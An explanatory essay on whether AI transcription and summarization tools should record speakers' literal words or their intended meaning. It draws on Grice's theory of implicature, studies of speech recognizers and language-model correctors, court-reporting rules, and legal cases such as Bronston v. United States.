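# Should AI transcribers and summarizers interpret what speakers meant or record what they said?

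## What is the difference between what someone said and what they meant?

Businesses use AI transcription and summarization software to turn recorded speech into meeting notes, clinics use it for medical notes, and police forces use it for incident reports. Many people who read these records never heard the conversation. They can usually tell what a speaker meant from the words alone, but people also hint, joke, complain politely and say the opposite of what they think. A record of such a remark can match the words closely and still mislead readers about what the speaker meant.

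Philosophers of language distinguish between a remark's literal meaning and its intended meaning. The literal meaning is what the words mean by themselves, apart from tone and the speaker's purpose. The intended meaning is what the speaker wanted listeners to understand.

In an invented example, a software team meets shortly before a launch. The manager asks whether the team can ship on Friday, and Dana says, "Oh, sure. Who needs testing?" The manager asks Lee to review the specs by Friday, and Lee says, "I'm away from Wednesday." The manager then announces that the launch is delayed, and Sam says, "Well, that's great news." Dana is objecting to shipping on Friday, and Lee is probably declining the review. Sam could be relieved or sarcastic, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

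### From recording to summary

*AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated meeting records in automotive engineering, describes how meeting software usually transcribes speech first and then summarizes it. Many systems clean up the transcript between these two steps.

The recording comes first and holds more of the meeting than any later step will have. It captures the words and their prosody (the pitch, stress, timing and loudness of speech), but not Dana's face or what the others were doing while Dana spoke. It also may not last long. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*, a help page for ChatGPT's recording feature, explains that the product transcribes speech live, generates notes afterwards, and uses the audio only for transcription before deleting it. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*, the audio is deleted immediately after transcription, while the transcripts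 and summaries stay for as long as the customer's policy sets. Once the audio is deleted, nobody can go back to hear how Dana sounded.

Speech recognition (ASR) turns audio into text, commonly with speaker labels. Tone is mostly lost, apart from what a question mark can carry, and so are some of the words. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, ran the recognizer Qwen3-ASR on 16 real meetings in which the speakers said "uh" or "um" 3,067 times. The recognizer correctly wrote 201 of them. Kim looked inside the model and found that, where a filler belonged, it was usually the second or third choice, behind the next proper word, so the model had not simply failed to detect the missing fillers. It also collapsed repetitions and completed cut-off words. These results come from one recognizer, but the losses matter to a reader judging a speaker's attitude, since a long "um" before Lee's answer might have been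 the clearest sign of reluctance.

A verbatim transcript keeps every word, including fillers, repetitions and false starts. A clean transcript removes those and otherwise keeps the speaker's wording. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, give a sentence in both forms: "I i [uh] li-like intended transcripts" becomes "I like intended transcripts". They call the clean form "intended", but they don't mean intended meaning in the sense above. Most training pipelines, they write, leave the choice between the two forms implicit, so even a plain transcript reflects somebody's decisions.

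In the clean-up step, a language model rewrites the raw transcript for readability. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen-Audio ASR Team, 2026) describes this as the conventional method, though the system it presents transcribes and cleans speech in a single pass. Cleaning removes fillers and stutters, fixes punctuation, and resolves self-corrections in favor of the speaker's "final intent". If the manager says "Thursday, no, Friday", the clean version has only Friday. This is nearly always harmless, but it is a judgment about what the speaker meant. The team reports that cleaning raised readability from 2.53 to 3.44 on its internal five-point scale. The single-pass system scored 3.44 for faithfulness, against 3.47 for the two-step method. These averages do not show how often the rewriting changed a speaker's point.

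Clean-up instructions can also remove evidence on purpose. *EuroSpeech* (2025), which built a speech corpus from parliamentary records, used a language model to remove "all annotations, procedural notes, timestamps, and non-verbal cues". This is sensible for training a speech recognizer, but in the invented meeting it would delete a typist's "(laughter)" after Dana's remark, which may be the only remaining sign of sarcasm.

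The next step is the summary. *OSynth* (2026), which evaluates meeting summarizers, prompts them for "key discussion points, decisions made, and outcomes" and gives them the transcript, sometimes with background about the team, but no audio. The summarizer therefore has only what the earlier steps kept, and it discards most of that too. One design, in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), first extracts facts from the transcript and filters out fillers such as "Mm-hmm" and hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...", although many people hedge their objections this way. Some newer models take the audio directly, and *Spoken DialogSum* (2025) found that such a model summarized emotion better than a pipeline that passed on only text.

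Public bodies already use this kind of process. According to NDX's *Minute*, the British government's Minute tool transcribes an uploaded recording with speaker labels, then uses a language model to write minutes that cite the transcript. *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for English councils, reports that 22 councils piloted Minute with real case data and that the ministry is building a wider service on it. The citations let a reader check the minutes against the transcribed words, but not hear how they were said.

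Sometimes no record of the exact words is kept. The standard AI recap in Microsoft Teams needs transcription switched on, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators. But Microsoft (2026) also announced a recap that saves neither a transcript nor a recording, for organizations that do not want to keep transcripts, and listed it as launched by early November 2026. If nobody took notes, that summary is the only record of what Dana, Lee and Sam said.

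### How a listener gets from the words to the meaning

Dana's colleagues would have understood the remark at once. The best-known account of how people do this is the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice introduced the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it, which listeners work out from context.

Grice describes conversation as a cooperative activity. Speakers normally say what the purpose of the talk calls for at that point, and listeners expect them to. He breaks this expectation down into maxims: give as much information as the purpose needs, do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark taken literally seems to break a maxim, the listener usually assumes the speaker is still cooperating and looks for something the speaker could have had in mind that would make the remark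 fit. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer would be relevant only if the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so that is what the passer-by implies.

Lee's reply works the same way. Spelled out, the manager's reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. Lee has stated only when an absence begins, and the request called for a yes or a no.
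2. Lee shows no sign of refusing to cooperate, so the remark is presumably an answer.
3. It can be an answer only if Lee thinks the absence gets in the way of the review.
4. Lee knows that the manager can see this and has done nothing to prevent the conclusion. So Lee has conveyed that the review will not happen by Friday.

Nobody goes through these steps consciously. Grice's requirement is only that a listener could replace the intuition with an argument of this kind.

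The meaning of an answer depends on the question as much as on the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a similar example, in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and Barb says, "I have to work." She means that she is not going. Had Alan asked what she was doing today, the same words would have meant that she was going to work. Likewise, "I'm away from Wednesday" would not be a refusal if someone had just asked about vacation plans, so a record that keeps Lee's answer but omits the manager's request leaves out what made the answer a refusal.

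Speakers can also take an implicature back. Lee could add, "but I'll read them on the train", which would cancel the implied refusal without contradiction, because Lee never said no. Grice made this point about implicatures that a form of words normally carries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies it to Barb, who could have added that she might be able to leave early. Lee couldn't take back the literal statement this way, because "I'm away from Wednesday, but I'm here all week" is inconsistent. A summarizer therefore needs to read on, since a speaker may cancel a hint several minutes after giving it.

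An implicature can also be vague. Grice holds that when several explanations would make a remark cooperative, the remark doesn't settle which one the speaker implied. Lee might mean "no" or "only if I get the specs by Tuesday". A summarizer who writes "Lee declined to review the specs" chooses one of these meanings and states it more firmly than Lee did.

Dana's remark involves irony, which is saying something while meaning something different, often the opposite. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a person or thing. In Grice's example, X has just betrayed A, and A says to people who know it, "X is a fine friend." The audience can see that A does not believe this and knows that A expects them to see it, so they look for a related thought A might be expressing. The obvious candidate is the opposite. Everyone in Dana's meeting knows that software needs testing and that Dana knows it. "Oh, sure" therefore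 comes across as "no", and "Who needs testing?" gives the reason. Grice's term covers only what people convey by stating something, and Dana asks a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as similar in many important ways, and the broader sense, which includes questions, is the useful one for meeting records.

Sam's remark is harder to interpret. It is sincere if Sam had unfinished work and welcomed the delay, but sarcastic if Sam had just promised a customer the launch date. Tone might help, since speakers often mark irony by intonation, but knowing Sam's situation would help most. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells a dispatcher in sunny Denver that "the weather's lovely". A dispatcher who missed the irony might expect the truck on time.

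A summarizer is often in the dispatcher's position. Grice says a listener draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that speaker and listener both have all this and know that they do. A language model reading a transcript has the words, the surrounding talk and broad general knowledge, but it usually lacks what the people in the room know about one another. To supply some of that, the fullest version of the prompt in *OSynth* includes a list of names and roles, a digest of recent emails and the meeting's agenda. An email in which Sam begs for another week would help the model work out what Sam meant more than greater skill with language would.

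### Quoting Dana and paraphrasing Dana

A paraphrase reports what someone said in the reporter's words, without quotation marks. Here are four ways to put Dana's answer on record.

| Form | Entry | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | Dana: "Oh, sure. Who needs testing?" | Correct about the words; the reader must work out the meaning |
| Literal paraphrase | Dana agreed to ship without testing. | False |
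| Interpreted paraphrase | Dana objected that there was no time to test. | Correct if the reading is right; the reader cannot check it |
| Marked interpretation | Dana said, "Oh, sure. Who needs testing?", apparently a sarcastic objection that there was no time to test. | Correct about the words; the reader can weigh the reading against them |

The literal paraphrase is the only false entry in the table, although it looks careful because it stays closest to what Dana said. Dana did not agree to anything, and a manager who acted on that note would ship untested software, believing Dana had approved it.

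A writer who quotes a speaker vouches for the words, which can be checked against the recording. A writer who paraphrases vouches for what the speaker was telling the meeting, even if that differs from the literal sense of the words. Paraphrasing also removes clues to the speaker's meaning. A reader who sees "Oh, sure. Who needs testing?" has a fair chance of catching the sarcasm, but a reader who sees only "agreed to ship without testing" has to rely on the writer to have understood the remark.

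Literal paraphrase does not always fail this badly. "Lee will be away from Wednesday" is true but omits the answer to the manager's request. Paraphrasing Sam's remark requires choosing a reading, and both "Sam welcomed the delay" and "Sam complained about the delay" go beyond the evidence. Each is an interpretive claim, a statement about what a speaker meant or felt that goes beyond the words spoken. A marked interpretation labels such a claim as interpretation and places it next to the words it rests on. It can also leave Sam's meaning open: "Sam said, 'Well, that's great news', and it was unclear whether this was relief or sarcasm."

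Researchers test summaries for faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports everything in a summary, and this standard seems to suit such cases. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an early large study, separated summaries that distort information in the source from summaries that add information a reader could not directly infer from it. It found at least one of these faults in more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries it examined. Recent definitions are stricter about inference. The instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) tests whether the source logically implies the sentence, and distinguishes explicit support, implicit support, contradiction and fabrication.

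These definitions suit news articles, but they give the wrong result for Dana's remark if the source is a bare transcript. As Grice points out, what a speaker says can be true while what the speaker implies is false, so the words of a remark need not entail its implicature. A strict checker with only the text could accept the false summary "Dana agreed" because Dana said "Oh, sure", and reject the true summary "Dana objected" as an unsupported inference. The result therefore depends largely on whether "the source" means the transcript or what Dana communicated to the people in the room.

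## Can a transcript avoid interpretation?

A transcriber can sometimes avoid these judgments by writing down the words and leaving the meaning to the reader, as with Dana's "Oh, sure. Who needs testing?" But with many other remarks, the transcriber has to work out what the speaker meant before knowing what to write.

### Choices a transcriber has to make

Speech has no punctuation marks. Suppose the manager in the invented meeting asks whether the team is finished, and Dana answers with the three words "no", "more" and "testing". "No more testing" means the team should stop, while "No. More testing" means it should carry on. Dana would probably pause after "no" in the second case, and a transcriber who noticed the pause would punctuate correctly. Leaving the punctuation out would still favor one meaning, because most readers would take the bare words as an order to stop.

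Even careful listening can't always settle what to write. *ETC-Bench* (Qian, Du et al., 2026) collects 181 kinds of written distinction, across 12 languages, that the sound of speech does not determine. Many are harmless, such as "2" and "two". But "Sara" and "Sarah" may be different people, and in Mandarin the words for "he" and "she" sound the same but are written with different characters. When a Mandarin speaker refers to a colleague with this pronoun, the transcriber has to decide whether the colleague is a man or a woman, even if the speaker gave no hint.

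Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026), in *Mind the Pause*, ran two speech recognizers on real conversations in Indian languages and found at least one filler, repetition or false start in about 30% of the transcribed sentences. They warn that deleting these words often breaks the grammar or the meaning. In English, for example, if the manager says, "Lee was going to, um, he's away from Wednesday", deleting the false start leaves "He's away from Wednesday", without Lee's name. Kumar and colleagues instead train a language model to rewrite the whole sentence, which can repair the grammar but also lets the model change more of the content.

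Spelling affects how readers judge a speaker. *The politics of transcription* (Bucholtz, 2000) criticizes spellings such as "enuf" and "iz", which researchers have used to make transcripts look like casual speech. Nearly everyone pronounces "enough" and "is" that way, so these spellings add no information about the sound and make the speaker look uneducated. Standard spelling doesn't fully solve the problem, because it erases real features of a dialect and can imply that the original speech was inadequate.

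A newspaper transcript that Bucholtz examined standardized some of a speaker's dialect and kept some of it. The transcript came from a 1992 radio discussion in which one panelist spoke African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. The newspaper changed his "police always messing with me" to "police are always messing with me", but kept his "ain't", although moments later he had switched to "It's not going to go away". The copy editor told Bucholtz that when sources use "broken English" the staff try to improve it. Bucholtz thought the result made the panelist sound like a plain-talking man on the street, though he was a doctoral candidate who later won a MacArthur "genius" grant. The newspaper also cut 67 lines, by her count, from the middle of his argument. It probably meant no harm, since newspapers are short of space, but the cuts left a string of sentences with no clear connection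 and damaged his meaning more than the way it rendered his dialect.

### Is every transcript an analysis?

Elinor Ochs, a linguistic anthropologist, argued in a 1979 essay, *Transcription as Theory*, that researchers begin their analysis when they transcribe. She noted, for example, that a transcript set out like a play puts each remark below the previous one, so readers take it as a reply. This suits most adult conversation but misleads readers about small children, who often ignore what someone has just said to them. Meeting transcripts use the same layout. If Sam muttered "Well, that's great news" to a neighbor about something else, the transcript would make it look like an answer to the manager.

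Bucholtz goes further, writing that "All transcripts take sides" because the choices in a transcript favor certain readings and speakers. Her main evidence is a case from 1995, when a public defender in California asked her to compare a videotaped police interrogation with the police transcript. The suspect, whose fiancée was also in custody, had offered to confess in return for a kiss from her. In the police version the officer tells him, "I'm not going to make you deal with anybody", which sounds like reassurance. Bucholtz heard "I'm not going to make a deal with anybody", followed by a condition, which sounds like bargaining. She also heard the suspect ask "Promise?" and the officer answer "Not before we talk", where the police version has only "(Unintelligible)". Here and elsewhere in the transcript, that label removed evidence that the officer was negotiating over a confession, even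 though it looks like the cautious choice. The defense submitted a revised transcript, but the prosecution persuaded the court that the man had confessed freely, and he received a life sentence under California's three-strikes law.

Bucholtz does not call her own version neutral. She worked from a poor third-generation copy of the tape, she had agreed to help the defense, and only the public defender checked what she heard.

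Some transcripts are better than others, even though transcribing involves interpretation. Hammersley (2010), in *Reproducing or constructing*, agrees that transcribers rely on interpretation, since people recognize words partly by grasping what the speaker could be saying. But he rejects the view, which he finds in some writing on research methods, that transcripts are a kind of fiction. Unlike a novelist inventing dialogue, a transcriber can mishear a speaker. Hammersley also holds that, pronunciation aside, there is only one true way to write down the words in a stretch of talk, but many true ways to describe behavior, including how someone says the words. On this view, "Oh, sure" is either right or wrong as a record of Dana's words, while "(sarcastically)" is one of several descriptions a transcriber might add.

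Some of these choices also matter much more than others. One way to judge a choice is to ask whether a reader would act differently on the alternative. Nobody acts differently on "two" than on "2", so a house rule can settle how to write numbers. But the choice between "make a deal" and "make you deal" could affect whether a court accepts a confession, so a transcriber who is unsure between them should show both.

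### A disputed apostrophe and a missing comma

Hammersley's one true way of writing the words can depend on what the speaker meant. In October 2024 a comedian at a Donald Trump rally called Puerto Rico a "floating island of garbage", and President Joe Biden responded on a video call with Latino activists. Madhani and Miller (2024), in *White House altered record of Biden's 'garbage' remarks despite stenographer concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the official stenographers wrote, "The only garbage I see floating out there is his supporters". Biden then continued, "his — his demonization of Latinos is unconscionable". The White House press office published the same words with "supporter's" in place of "supporters". Biden calls Trump's supporters garbage in the stenographers' version, while in the press office's version he calls what one supporter said about Latinos garbage, and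 the repeated "his" restarts the phrase.

The two spellings sound the same, though a pause might favor one of them. So the stenographers were also interpreting when they wrote the plural, although they had less at stake than the press office. The press office had conferred with Biden, who knew what he had meant but also had a reason to prefer the apostrophe. He said on social media that he had been talking about the rhetoric at the rally.

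The head of the stenographers' office objected to the procedure and took no position on which spelling was right. The two stenographers on duty had said that any edit needed their supervisor's approval, but the press office published its version before the supervisor could review the audio. In an email that Madhani and Miller obtained, the supervisor wrote that the press office could withhold a transcript over a difference in interpretation but "cannot edit it independently". The version for the National Archives now differed from the public one. A transcript with a note giving both spellings and Biden's explanation would have served readers better than either version alone.

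In a Louisiana case, a transcript lacked a comma that would have changed the meaning of a suspect's words. Warren Demesme told detectives in an interview, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". Police in the United States have to stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer. ABA Journal's *Did suspect ask for a 'lawyer dog' or a 'lawyer, dawg'* gives the alternative reading in its title. "Dawg" is a slang form of address, like "man" or "buddy", and with a comma before it, the sentence asks for a lawyer.

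The state's supreme court declined to hear Demesme's appeal in October 2017 and gave no reasons, but one justice wrote separately. Crichton (2017), in *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme*, called the remark an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" that did not oblige the police to stop. The request might have failed his test even with correct punctuation, because it was conditional. Crichton noted that Demesme had led up to it with "if y'all think I did it", and cited an earlier case in which "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was not a clear enough request. But writing "lawyer dog" as if it were one phrase made the request look stranger than it was. Crichton applied a legal standard based on what a reasonable officer would have understood in the circumstances, and the officers heard the remark aloud, while readers of the opinion have only the spelling.

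### Court reporters and African American English

The transcript at least recorded Demesme's words, but transcribers who do not know a dialect well can get the words wrong too. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested this with certified court reporters in Philadelphia. Certifying organizations require either 95% or 98% accuracy, but VICE notes that they test candidates on Standard American English. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that 27 court reporters in the study transcribed and paraphrased recorded clips of African American speech. They produced 2,241 transcriptions, an average of 83 each.

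None of the court reporters reached 95% accuracy. Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, the lead author's account of the study, gives an average accuracy of 82.9% by word and 59.5% by whole sentence. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, and years of experience made no significant difference. The errors changed the content in 31% of the transcriptions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019). That is most of the sentences they got wrong. In an example from Pulse Uganda's *Speaking Black Dialect in Courtrooms Can Have Striking Consequences* (2024), a speaker said, "He don't be in that neighborhood", meaning that the man is not usually there, and a court reporter wrote, "We going to be in this neighborhood."

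The reporters did even worse at paraphrasing, getting only about 33% of the sentences right, so they must have written down many sentences correctly without understanding them. This strengthens the case for quoting over paraphrasing, since a reader who knows the dialect can recover a meaning that the transcriber missed. But a reader who doesn't know the dialect can misunderstand even a perfect transcript. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on a training event for judges mentions "a minute", which in African American English can mean a long time. A judge who took the phrase literally would misunderstand the speaker.

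The experiment may understate how accurate court reporters are at work. In The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019), two court reporters' associations objected that it lacked safeguards available in real proceedings, such as a live display of the transcript. A display lets people in court catch mistakes as they happen, if someone who knows the dialect is reading it. Professional rules cover the separate question of what court reporters may change in a transcript.

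### How word error rate depends on the reference

Developers usually judge speech recognizers by their word error rate. They line up the machine's output with a reference transcript and count three kinds of mistake: wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and extra words (insertions, I). They then divide the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

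Word error rate counts every mistake equally, whatever it does to the meaning. Suppose Lee says, "I can't review the specs." A machine that writes "I can review the specs" reverses the meaning but gets only one word in five wrong, an error rate of 20%. A machine that writes "I uh can't review the spec" keeps the meaning but has an error rate of 40%, because it adds one word and gets another wrong.

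The score also depends on the reference transcript. When someone stutters, a verbatim transcript includes every repeated syllable and a clean one leaves the repetitions out, so a recognizer that scores well against one may score badly against the other. In *What Counts as an Error*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) measured this effect with 11 recognizers and 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. Each sample had both a verbatim and a clean transcript. They also reviewed recent papers from the main speech conferences and found only one that had scored systems against both.

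| Recognizer | Error rate against verbatim transcript | Rank | Error rate against clean transcript | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA CTC | 17.2% | 1 | 27.4% | 5 |
| NVIDIA Canary | 22.0% | 2 | 13.9% | 1 |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | 25.0% | 3 | 16.1% | 2 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.5% | 4 | 25.6% | 4 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 28.3% | 6 | 23.8% | 3 |

The best recognizer for verbatim transcripts came fifth for clean ones, though the three weakest systems came last on both lists. A speech therapist who needs to see which syllables a client repeats would choose the CTC model, while someone who stutters and wants to dictate an article would choose Canary.

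Toyin and colleagues trace the difference to how the models work. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model derives its text mainly from the sound at each moment. Canary and Whisper use the whole recording and the words they have already written, so when the sound is unclear, they tend to write what would normally come next. The NVIDIA models showed this pattern even though they learned mostly from the same data, which suggests that design matters as well as training data.

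A model that writes what would normally come next can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. One speaker said, "you're you're you're a bully", and Canary wrote "you're bullied", which turns an accusation into sympathy. Another said "just kind of bureaucratic stuff", with a stutter on "bureaucratic", and Canary wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". The CTC model's mistakes are often easier to spot. When a speaker said "therapy" after several repetitions, it wrote "they they a rapi", which no reader would take for a real quotation.

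Scores that compare meaning do not reliably catch such errors either. BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are, gave "you're bullied" 0.94 out of 1 and Whisper's version of the same remark, "your your bullet", 0.84. Toyin and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough to evaluate clean transcripts, and that developers should state which kind of transcript they aim for. Their results cover only one collection of English recordings.

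The problem extends beyond stuttering. Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and clean transcripts of the same meetings in AMI, a widely used set of recordings. Both versions contained the same content, yet scoring one against the other gave a word error rate of 12.1%. When they scored Whisper on these meetings, about 60% of its reported errors came from differences of style rather than lost content. When buyers compare two products' published error rates, the difference may therefore reflect how each product handles filler words like "um".

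### Letting the user choose the kind of transcript

If recognizers choose between verbatim and clean output anyway, users could make that choice instead. Wagner and colleagues built a version of Whisper with a setting for it. They trained the model on pairs of transcripts of the same recording, each starting with a tag for its style. Without such tags, a model trained on a mixture of the two styles kept or dropped hesitations unpredictably.

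They also tested whether Whisper needed to learn anything new about sound. They froze its existing parameters and trained only the new tags and a few other added symbols, using English recordings. They scored how well the model marked hesitations, repetitions and similar events with F1, which combines the share of events found with the share of marks that are correct. The score rose from 10% to 79% on German speech and from 12% to 53% on English. Whisper could evidently already detect many of these events but lacked an instruction to write them down, much as Kim found with the missing fillers in Qwen3-ASR. Further training of the part of the model that writes the text raised the scores to 94% on German and 91% on English. The German scores come from only 202 recordings, in which speakers produced hesitations and other events on purpose, so ordinary German meetings may be harder.

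The verbatim setting also marks sounds such as laughter and sighs, so it could keep the laugh after Dana's remark, whereas the clean-up instructions in *EuroSpeech* would delete that laugh. The clean setting still involves interpretation. Wagner and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write the clean versions of the conversational recordings, so their system learned from GPT-4o's interpretations of what the speakers were trying to say. But because the system has both settings, an organization can keep both versions, and readers can know which one they have.

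### When a language model corrects the transcript

During clean-up, a language model can also try to correct the recognizer's mistakes. If its training data included enough medical writing, it may correct "forxa" to "forxiga", a diabetes drug. It may also replace an unusual but correct phrase with a common one.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, worked out how to count both effects. They compare the transcript before and after correction with a reference. A repaired word was wrong before and is right afterwards, and a damaged word was right before and is wrong afterwards. They count insertions separately:

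fall in word error rate = (repaired words − damaged words + insertions removed) / words in the reference

Suppose a model corrects a 1,000-word transcript. It fixes 20 wrong words and removes 2 inserted ones, but it also changes 12 correct words to wrong ones. The error rate falls by one percentage point, and that figure doesn't show the 12 new errors. Kudryavtsev and colleagues therefore also report the break-rate, which is the share of initially error-free transcripts that contain at least one error after correction.

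They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on three sets of recordings. It corrected its own first drafts and the output of a separate recognizer, each once from the text alone and once with the audio. The table gives the break-rates.

| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recognizer's output, text only | Recognizer's output, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
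| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In one medical recording, the draft correctly had "loss of hair". Gemini changed it to "loss of hearing" when working without the audio, but left it alone when it had the audio. In another case, the recognizer had misspelled oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol", and Gemini, without the audio, changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The accounting omits this change because the word was wrong both before and after, but a doctor could notice the misspelling much more easily than the wrong drug.

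Word error rate doesn't show most of this. When Gemini corrected its own medical drafts, the error rate fell by 0.88 points without the audio and by 0.79 points with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The choice of reference is again part of the reason. With the audio, Gemini's output contained 14 extra instances of "uh", up from 6 in the drafts, and the scoring counted each one as a mistake. It also kept spellings such as "post operative" where the reference had one word.

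The break-rates also have limits, because they include changes that affect only spelling and the two natural sets contained few error-free drafts. The prompts differed too. Without the audio, Gemini had to correct likely mistakes and leave anything doubtful unchanged. With the audio, it had to transcribe the recording, using the draft as a hint. The stricter text-only instructions should have reduced the damage, so they probably don't explain why Gemini did more damage without the audio. But when it had the audio, Gemini may have largely ignored the draft and transcribed the recording again. If so, the low break-rates are little evidence of how well it corrects drafts.

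Access to the recording clearly helped Gemini, but it didn't consistently reduce the damage done by Voxtral, an open-weight model that seldom changed anything when it had only the text. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model that the researchers tested only with audio, introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the error-free transcripts in two of the three sets. Having the recording therefore doesn't make a corrector safe. A corrector also can't use the recording once the product has deleted it, as ChatGPT's recording feature does after transcription.

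## What do court reporters, interpreters and parliamentary reporters do?

Long before software could transcribe speech, courts and parliaments had to decide how much a record-keeper may interpret. Court reporters in the United States write down the words and leave others to interpret them. Interpreters have to convey the meaning in another language, and British parliamentary reporters may tidy a speech if they keep its meaning.

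### Court reporters: what the witness said

A US court reporter writes the official transcript of a trial or a deposition (sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial). *Making the Record* (2022), the National Court Reporters Association's guide for lawyers, compares the reporter to a mirror that shows "what was actually said, not what was intended". If a lawyer says "plaintiff" but means "defendant", the reporter writes "plaintiff". Texas Courts' *Uniform Format Manual* likewise requires reporters to keep grammatical errors, changes of thought and misstatements.

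Federal courts have the same rule, with one exception. Under U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, as it stood in 2020, reporters normally leave out false starts, stutters and "uhms and ahs" to make the transcript readable, but must include them if omitting them "could change a statement's meaning". A federal transcript is therefore not fully verbatim, and the reporter has to consider meaning. If Lee testified, "I'm, um, away from Wednesday", the reporter would have to decide whether omitting the "um" could change the meaning.

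Even light editing can change what a witness answered. *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (2001), from the Board Governing the Recording of Judicial Proceedings, which regulates court reporters in New Mexico, describes a firm that edited a reporter's deposition transcript and sent it out under the reporter's signature. In the original, the lawyer began, "Were you able to work at all", the witness cut in with "Huh-uh", and the lawyer finished the question with "while you were doing that". The firm's version put the whole question first, followed by "No." That is a fair reading of "Huh-uh", but the witness may have meant being unable to work at all, and the edited answer covers only the time the witness was "doing that".

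Court reporters can add short notes in parentheses about what happens in the room. Texas's list of recommended notes includes "(Weeping)", "(Pausing)", "(Pointing)" and "(Moving head up and down)", but not "(Sarcastically)". Anyone in the courtroom can see a witness weep, but a reporter who calls a witness sarcastic is interpreting what the witness meant.

Federal and Texas rules make the lawyers, and sometimes the judge, responsible for getting important gestures and long pauses on the record. NCRA's guide gives the example of a witness who describes how far away he stood by saying, "From where I'm sitting to about there." The answer would be useless on paper, so the lawyer states for the record that the witness is pointing to the edge of the jury box, about nine feet away. The rules don't mention tone of voice, but a lawyer can handle it the same way. If a witness says "Oh, sure" and the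 lawyer asks, "Do you mean that?", the transcript will contain the witness's own explanation.

It is hard to describe behavior, such as a nod, without interpreting it. NCRA accepts "(witness nods)" when no spoken answer follows, but considers it improper for the reporter to interpret the gesture. Texas allows the reporter to write that the person indicated yes or no. That is usually safe, though in Bulgaria a nod traditionally means no. Some jurisdictions allow reporters to note nonverbal behavior only if a judge or lawyer has remarked on it, according to *Nonverbal Communication in Legal Transcripts*, a guide from AAERT, an association of electronic court reporters.

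Reporters show this restraint because the judge or jury decides what a witness meant and whether to believe it, after lawyers for both sides have asked their questions. A reporter who wrote "(sarcastically)" would be giving evidence about the witness without taking an oath or facing questions, and appeal judges, who usually have only the transcript, might take the note as fact. Reporters may, however, ask speakers to clarify their words. NCRA's *Guidelines for Professional Practice* advises reporters working by video to interrupt as often as they need to and to note in the transcript that they did. Most meeting software cannot interrupt a speaker to check a word.

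### Bronston's Swiss bank account

The Supreme Court's decision in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) depended on the exact words of one answer. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer for a creditor asked, "Do you have any bank accounts in Swiss banks, Mr. Bronston?" Bronston said, "No, sir." The lawyer asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

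Both answers were true, since Bronston had no Swiss account at the time and his company had once had one. But he had previously had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and his second answer implied, in Grice's sense, that he had never had one. The lawyer had asked about Bronston's own accounts, and a cooperative speaker who had held one would have mentioned it.

A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably draw this conclusion. But he held that the perjury statute, which punishes witnesses for stating what they do not believe, does not cover a true statement that implies something false. An answer about the company should have alerted the lawyer, whose job was to pin the witness down. "Did you ever have one yourself?" would have forced Bronston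 to tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie. Burger also did not want juries to guess whether a witness who gave an unresponsive answer had meant to mislead.

Burger took context into account. The trial judge had imagined a witness who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. Someone who entered 50 times did enter five times, but Burger doubted that this made the answer even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. He also pointed out that "five" answers the question directly and gives the lawyer no reason to ask again.

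Suppose a summarizer had written, "Bronston said he had never had a Swiss bank account." Most listeners would have understood him that way, but the summary would attribute to him a false statement he avoided making, and that difference decided whether he had committed a crime. Another summary, "Bronston said the company had an account in Zurich," would be accurate but would hide the evasion because it omits the question. A reader needs the exact words of both the question and the answer.

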